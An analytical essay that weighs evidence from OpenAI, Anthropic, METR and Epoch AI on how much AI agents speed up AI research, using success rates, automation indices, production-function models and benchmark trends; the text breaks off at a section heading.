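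She might save more than this, because she can do other work while the agent runs and can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. OpenAI's September post reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate with some human help must have been more than double the unaided rate. But an intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of joint debugging, so the higher rate doesn't show how much time people saved.

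OpenAI defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail, when working without help, at most tasks that would take a person one working day.

Success also varies a lot with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

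| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication tasks overall | 69% |
| Analysis tasks overall | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models) | 25% |

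The tasks near the top are probably easier to check. A training run that crashes leaves an error message, but a change to a serving system can pass its tests and still fail when thousands of people use it. The tasks may also differ in length, since an expert might answer a technical question in minutes but need days to change a serving system.

Researchers have changed what they use agents for. In January, most of the text that OpenAI's agents generated was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents generated more text for every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring. High-level planning still accounted for very little of the text. That share probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, because a recommendation to drop a project takes a paragraph, while its code takes thousands of lines. Still, it suggests that researchers mostly use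 agents to carry out plans.

### How a model grades the sessions

According to OpenAI's September post, the company produced its first set of success rates with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and left out points on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. The November figures come from an updated version of the method.

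Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the results in either direction. If 100 sessions include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain cases, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The problem is probably worst for exploratory research, where nobody may know for months whether an idea was good.

The classifier could also mistake a failure for a success. According to TechRadar, OpenAI reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later and fixes it in a new session, the first session's record may still look like a success.

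Time estimates that are too high would also inflate the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, because some one-hour tasks would be counted in that group. METR had a similar problem when it used a language model to estimate time savings from transcripts. But a constant error would make agents look better in every month, so it wouldn't explain why the rate doubled.

According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the increase could come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if agents succeeded at 40% of debugging tasks and 6% of design tasks in March, and researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the average would be 23%. If researchers then learned to delegate only debugging, the average would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents. But people also give harder tasks to agents they trust more, and OpenAI says in its September post that researchers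 increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, so the figures could just as easily understate the improvement.

### Naam's 15-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam concluded from OpenAI's September data that real AI research is at least ten times harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam put their 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and found July's results similar to the average for the whole period. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours.

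The comparison between July and the average is weak evidence that the horizon was flat. If the horizon had doubled steadily from 10 minutes in January to 20 in July, the average would have been about 14 minutes, and the difference from July would be easy to miss on a chart. OpenAI interpreted the same data as showing that success rates generally increased over those months.

The November figures allow a rough test. Assume that each doubling in a task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant factor. Taking the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the factor is 0.50 for March and 0.63 for October. The implied horizons are:

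| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam and OpenAI could therefore both be right. The tasks that agents complete half the time became about 2.6 times as long, while the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures, because they come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. But Naam's November update also finds slow growth at 80% success from June to October, and gives an adjusted horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

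His adjustment raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such failures greatly affect an 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so some of the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's records comes from the requests rather than the agents' abilities.

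The 80% horizon is most relevant to whether AI could do research without people. If a task has five steps and one failure ruins it, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the task only about a third of the time. But when a researcher checks each result, an agent that succeeds half the time on longer tasks can still save her hours. The growth in the 50% horizon is therefore better evidence of how much agents help researchers today.

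### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic measures how much of its research AI does, instead of how often AI succeeds. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of them:

- **AL0:** AI has no involvement.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
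- **AL5:** AI works with no human in the loop.

A team might want to know whether a cleaner set of maths problems would improve its next model. At AL3, a researcher might ask an agent for a script that filters the problems, correct the script, and then ask for the next step. At AL4, she would ask the agent to find out whether cleaner problems help, and would review its plan and conclusions. At AL5, an agent would notice the flawed problems, test a replacement and put it into the training data, all without being asked.

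Anthropic applied these levels to Slack messages and other internal records. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the AI R&D work that the index covers, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

The main reason for caution about Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is that Claude also made the ratings, and a model could give too much credit to work by similar models. The ratings also depend on what people wrote down. If an engineer thinks about a problem on a walk and then sends an agent a short request, the record may show only the agent's long reply. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It plans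 to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one using internal data. Those evaluators could have people rate a random sample of the same records and compare their ratings with Claude's.

The growth in the index could also exaggerate how quickly Claude's role changed. AL3 and AL4 differ in whether human direction is close or high-level. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all into AL4. The increase from under 1% to 26% is still strong evidence of a change if Claude applied the same standard to both months.

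Even a perfectly accurate index could be consistent with very different speedups. Suppose the shares are of the time the work would have taken without AI, and the 26% that Claude leads now takes people a tenth as long. If AI saves no time on the rest, the overall speedup is 1.3x. If people also do the 64% at AL3 twice as fast, it is 2.2x. If supervising Claude instead takes as long as doing the work, there is no speedup.

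### Narrower tests at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports three measures of how well Claude does particular kinds of research work. The broadest is the share of Claude Code sessions that succeed. Anthropic divides sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems with no clear specification. On open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

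In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

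A Claude model also judged these sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. This standard is fairly strict, but users won't correct mistakes they don't notice. The 76% is compatible with OpenAI's much lower rates because Anthropic classified tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take, and an open-ended question can have a quick answer.

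The second measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

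These multiples measure how much faster a program runs, not how much faster research gets done. They depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups for real training. The comparison with a person working on the same code is more informative, and it shows that Claude is now much better at this kind of optimisation than a skilled researcher given a working day. However, the task has a clear target and clear checks, and Claude can try hundreds of changes and time each one.

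Anthropic's third measure tests judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

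With 129 moments, the 95% interval for the 64% is roughly 56% to 72%. A larger problem is that Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so many sensible alternatives would have looked better. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so none of them could be seen to fail. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours Claude.

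If these rates held for all decisions, Claude's suggestion would be better than the researcher's choice more than half the time only if researchers chose poorly in at least 68% of cases (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.5). Claude is therefore probably still worse than Anthropic's researchers at choosing the next step. It could help them anyway, since they can ignore its bad suggestions.

### Whole research projects

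The difference between tasks with clear goals and tasks that need judgement also appears when agents run entire projects. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the score, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

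Agents did much worse in a test without such a score. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a team based at Princeton gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers supplied the questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with over half of their budget for AI use unspent. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Two projects are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But reviewer bias would not easily explain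 the unused time and money.

### Ranking the phases

Agents' success rates alone would put communication first among Epoch AI's six phases, then analysis, then building. But a high success rate on short tasks may save little time. An agent that succeeds at 69% of one-hour memos saves at most 41 minutes per attempt, while one that succeeds at 25% of eight-hour coding tasks can save two hours. A ranking by time saved would probably look more like this:

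| Phase | Evidence | Likely time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Largest use of agents at OpenAI in January; 25% to 43% unaided success | Most |
| Run | 79% success at monitoring, 35% at launching | A lot for monitoring, less for launching |
| Analyze | 58% success | Moderate |
| Communicate | 69% success | Moderate, because many tasks are short |
| Design | Claude good at optimising towards a score, worse at open-ended questions | Little, except with a clear goal |
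| Decide | Minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI | Least |

The order of the first four phases is uncertain because it relies mostly on one company's records, and because the difference between monitoring training runs and launching them is larger than the differences between phases. Some direct evidence supports putting building first, since TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several.

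The low ranking of design and decisions is better supported, because several kinds of evidence agree. OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea they named, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

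These are a few people's recollections, and people easily forget where an idea came from. Researchers may also make the decisions themselves because they enjoy doing so or because the company wants a person to be responsible, so low use of agents doesn't prove that agents would decide badly. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

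## How faster tasks translate into faster research

AI agents save researchers more time on writing code than on deciding what to try. The effect on research as a whole therefore depends on how much of the work is coding, and on how useful extra code is when the other work hasn't sped up.

The simplest calculation uses Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. The same arithmetic applies to a researcher's time. If coding takes up a share β of her work and becomes g times faster:

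overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

If half of a 40-hour project is coding and coding becomes 8 times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours instead of 20. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the whole project takes 22.5 hours, a speedup of about 1.8x. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 2x.

This assumes that she does the same project in the same way. But when code takes little time to write, people can write more of it in place of other work. A researcher who used to spend a day choosing which of five ideas to test might now ask an agent to implement all five. Her speedup can then exceed the limit given by Amdahl's law.

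### Production functions

Economists represent this with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amount of each input. The most common one, Cobb-Douglas, would be:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If β is 0.5, a researcher who produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work gets √8 (about 2.83) times as much research done. Each extra line of code adds less research than the one before, but still adds some.

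A CES function (constant elasticity of substitution), like the one Demirer and colleagues fitted to the steps from code to releases, is more general:

research output = (β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa, so the result is the same as Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At higher values, code can substitute for other work more easily.

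### Eight times as much code

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa used these formulas to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic, where staff merge about eight times as much code per person as they did before coding agents. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as concise and useful as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 2.8x.

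The result barely depends on σ, because producing eight times as much code is different from coding eight times as fast. The amount of code also depends on how long people spend coding, which changes when coding gets faster. In the table below, the second column follows from the CES formula, and the other results are Kwa's.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8x as fast | Uplift if code output is 8x | Coding speed implied by 8x output | Share of time now spent coding |
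|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | Impossible | | |
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 2.75x | 23x | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8x | 2.83x | 8x | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5x | 2.91x | 4.8x | 83% |
| 3 | 5.7x | 3.07x | 4.2x | 95% |

The uplift is close to 2.8x whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time out of coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will move their time into coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

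This is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the actual 8-fold rise. If output had risen 30-fold, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.5x to 8.5x. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out low values of σ. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher who stopped coding could do only twice as much other work, so she could use at most twice as much code. He thinks σ is at least 0.5, because he finds it implausible that staff code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding. Records of how staff spend their time could test this, although it is hard to define time spent coding when an agent writes nearly all the code.

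The uplift depends much more on the share of time spent coding than on σ. Kwa chose a share of 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked considered reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9x with a share of 30% and 4.3x with 70%.

### Is the new code worth as much?

AI probably speeds up important code less than throwaway scripts. Kwa modelled this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with a much smaller speedup for high-stakes work. For example, if each used to take half of coding time, low-stakes code might now be 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.5x. It ranges from 2.3x to 2.7x across the divisions he considers plausible.

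AI-written code may also be longer without doing more. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had worked both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), though METR's original analysis could not rule out chance. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4x, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code would then give an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.

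Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about half of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. The newer models don't seem to write much wordier code, so most of that later growth should reflect more work getting done. But he acknowledges that fast coding could make code longer, because researchers no longer have time to read it all and tidy it up.

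Some of the code may also come from Cadillac tasks. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The formulas already allow for some fall in the value of code as people write more of it, but the actual fall could be steeper.

People may also code more than they should because they enjoy it. Suppose coding becomes 6 times as fast, and researchers go from spending half their time on it to two-thirds. They produce 8 times as much code but only two-thirds as much other work, so under Cobb-Douglas their uplift is 2.3x. Someone who counted the extra code but missed the drop in other work would estimate 2.8x.

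The eightfold figure is also an average per contributor, so a few very productive people can raise it. If half of the staff produced 15 times as much code and the rest produced no more than before, the average would be 8x. But the average uplift would be only 2.4x, because extra code has diminishing returns for each person.

If AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. Speedups outside coding seem likely to matter, since researchers also use agents to answer technical questions and monitor training runs.

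Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks the true uplift is probably above 2x. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but objects to relying so heavily on a single metric. He gives the example of code that is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of which has very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and Cobb-Douglas then gives an uplift of only 1.6x.

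Uncertainty about length and usefulness affects the estimate more than the choice of formula does. An uplift of around 2x seems more likely than 2.8x, unless AI helps a lot with work other than coding.

### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, suggests a Cobb-Douglas formula for progress in AI algorithms:

research progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

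Labour here means how fast the staff effectively work. If a company doubles both labour and computing power, its research goes twice as fast. If it raises only labour, by Kwa's 2.8x, research goes 1.8 times as fast. With labour alone, it would need an uplift of about 3.5x to double its research speed.

AI progress as a whole speeds up less than this, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. AI research doesn't directly speed up the second part, so the 1.8x becomes 1.5x overall, and doubling the overall speed of progress takes an uplift of 5.3x.

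Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They lead to very different results.

| Labour exponent | Research progress at 2.8x uplift | Overall AI progress at 2.8x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 1.2x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 1.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 1.7x | 3.7x |

Anthropic's estimate is even more conservative than the top row. When its staff reported a 4x productivity gain in spring 2026, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical and notes that doubling would take about 8x in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His formula gives 40x only if the labour exponent is about 0.25. Anthropic could also have meant that its staff poll was a poor measure of uplift,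 in which case the 40x isn't comparable.

The formula treats AI as making each researcher work faster. AI that acts like additional researchers should help less, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by raising total research effort to a power below 1. With a power of 0.7, for example, doubling the effort would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. Running sixteen agents at once is probably more like having extra colleagues than like thinking sixteen times as fast.

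Companies are also buying more chips. Tripling computing power in a year would raise research effort by a factor of 1.6 under Greenblatt's exponents. In Kwa's example, a company has 8 times as much computing power after two years and reaches an uplift of 3.5x. Its research effort would be 5.1 times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of 2. Actual progress would grow less than effort if good ideas become harder to find.

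### Can labour replace computing power?

A Cobb-Douglas formula implies that more labour always helps, even if the number of chips stays the same. Critics of this view argue that labour and computing power are strong complements. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a team with no free chips has to wait, however many good ideas it has.

How much this objection matters depends on how large the uplift is. The table below uses Greenblatt's weights in a CES formula. Computing power is held fixed, and σ now describes how easily labour can replace computing power.

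| σ | Research progress at 2.8x uplift | Research progress at 30x uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 2.1x |
| 1 | 1.8x | 6.5x |
| 2.58 | 1.9x | 13x |

The value of σ only modestly affects estimates of the current speedup, unless it is close to zero. It matters far more for predictions about a future in which AI does most of the research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest one can easily replace the other. The data fit this pattern, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

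But frontier models also grew, so testing an idea at full scale took more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the newest models. The estimate for σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that result is right, additional labour doesn't speed up research unless the company can also run more large experiments.

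Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. This assumption keeps the number of possible large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

One reply to the critics is that researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale gives the same answer, a company can run a thousand times as many. Companies already do this, though, so to save more computing power, AI would have to improve the choice of experiments or make small tests more informative. Some improvements may also show their value only in large models.

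Greenblatt and Lifland give another reply in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which asks readers to imagine an AI company with as much computing power as today's leaders but fewer and slower researchers. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress than today's leaders should also expect a company with more and faster researchers to make much more.

The argument doesn't work if the two inputs are perfect complements and companies have already balanced them. Slower staff would then leave chips idle, but faster staff wouldn't speed up progress because there would be no spare chips for them to use. Companies may be close to this balance, since they choose how many people and chips to pay for. But the argument holds up fairly well if labour can replace computing power even a little. With σ at 0.5, halving the speed of staff would reduce progress to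 0.65x, and doubling it would raise progress to 1.4x.

### Bottlenecks that companies report

OpenAI describes computing power as "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. It also expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks to become the main limits on progress.

OpenAI's survey of what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents allows a rough check on Greenblatt's exponents. If losing 40% of headcount is as bad as losing 30% of computing power, and Cobb-Douglas applies, the labour exponent is about 0.41, within Greenblatt's range. The agents would then make research about 1.2 times as fast. But losing colleagues is different from everyone working more slowly, so the exact value means little.

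At Anthropic, code review is the clearest example of work that could slow down the rest. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. In response, it has Claude check every proposed change before merging it. Anthropic gives no figures for how long changes wait for review, so the size of this bottleneck is unknown.

Removing one bottleneck also makes others more important. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power, so researchers increasingly have to decide which ones are worth running. Agents are weakest at that kind of decision.

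### Do the gains sustain themselves?

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next model, which can then speed up research further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

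Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must add about 15%, compounded continuously.

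Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9% to staff productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI was still unclear. The 9% figure follows if productivity rose over those 16 points from 1x to the 4x that Anthropic's researchers reported. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would multiply research effort by only 1.5, so progress would slow unless companies added more people or chips.

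The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. Applying Greenblatt's exponent for labour reduces the 9% to about 5%. But the recent gain per point may be higher than the average. If productivity had reached only 1.33x after the first 8 points, the next 8 would have tripled it to 4x, a gain of 14% per point.

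The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. The higher estimate would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But the threshold would rise if research effort is growing faster than they assume. It may be, since the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

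Even if progress starts to sustain itself, it may not do so for long, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of training. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one free only halves the total, for the same reason that instant coding can only double a researcher's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts". But their calculation leaves out the money that better models earn, which companies can spend on more chips.

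Better data from AI companies would make these estimates much narrower. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how quickly the companies' algorithms are improving and how the companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

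## Whether public capability trends have sped up

If AI makes AI research faster, new models should improve faster than growth in computing power and staff would explain. Anyone can look for this in public test scores, without access to a company's records. But a faster trend wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because several other changes could have the same effect:

- Companies might expand their computing power or staff faster than they used to.
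- A new training method can raise scores quickly. From 2024, companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.
- Better software around a model, such as a tool for running code, can raise its scores. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks such tools explain much of the recent progress.
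- Companies might train models for the skills that benchmarks test, so that scores rise faster than usefulness.
- A company might release models sooner after training them, which makes the trend look steeper while the delay is shrinking.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor guide to a long trend, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that:

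expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and s reflects how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and values of s together from the available results. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models that were never given the same test. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

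Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain because it relies partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI says to treat with caution. Epoch AI also looked for one sudden change, but the acceleration may have been gradual.

Coding agents arrived in 2025, too late to have caused a speed-up that began in April 2024. Programmers did have autocomplete and chatbots by then, but METR's first trial found that AI was still slowing experienced developers down a year later. Models released in spring 2024 also depended on research done months earlier.

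Reasoning models are a better explanation for the speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first one came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The speedup is estimated to have started five months before that release, but the estimate comes from fitting two connected straight lines, which can date a change earlier than the models that caused it. This also suggests that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without much help from AI. Another doubling would therefore be only weak evidence of AI's help unless a similar cause could be ruled out.

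The index shows no clear sign of a second acceleration since agents arrived. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Adding 14 points a year gives about 167 by September 2026, and Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead with Astra, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166.

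But a modest speedup could easily fail to show up in the index. If progress had become 1.2 times as fast in January 2026, that would have added only about 2 points to the best score by September, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model is often three to five points wide. If the pace had doubled instead, it would have added about 9 points, which would be much easier to detect.

### METR's time horizons

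METR's time horizons for 50% success began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, according to Epoch AI. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023.

These estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With its previous set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165.3 days since 2023, so changing the tasks made recent progress look about 26% faster.

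Reinforcement learning may also explain the faster growth in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning uses only 1% of a company's training budget, the company can spend ten times as much on it without raising the total by much. Once it uses half the budget, spending on it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

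The index and the time horizons show similar trends. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 130 days.

Estimates of time horizons became too uncertain to show a new acceleration just as agents became capable enough to cause one. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

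The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model to find the limit of its abilities, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. If a model succeeds at most of the ten-hour tasks and there are few longer ones, its horizon could be 15 hours or 60.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement.

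METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for a new AI evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capabilities were already improving exponentially before agents arrived, so the continuation of that trend doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up.

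Longer tasks make it possible to test stronger models, but adding them is expensive. If a task takes an expert four weeks and the expert charges $100 an hour, timing one attempt costs $16,000. Several attempts are better than one, because people's speeds vary a lot. Experts may also disagree about whether a model has succeeded at tasks that depend on judgement.

The weaker results on judgement also affect how to interpret every trend in this section. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics, and most benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in 2024 on tasks without easily checked answers. Progress on benchmarks could therefore speed up while models improve no faster at choosing research directions.

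### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

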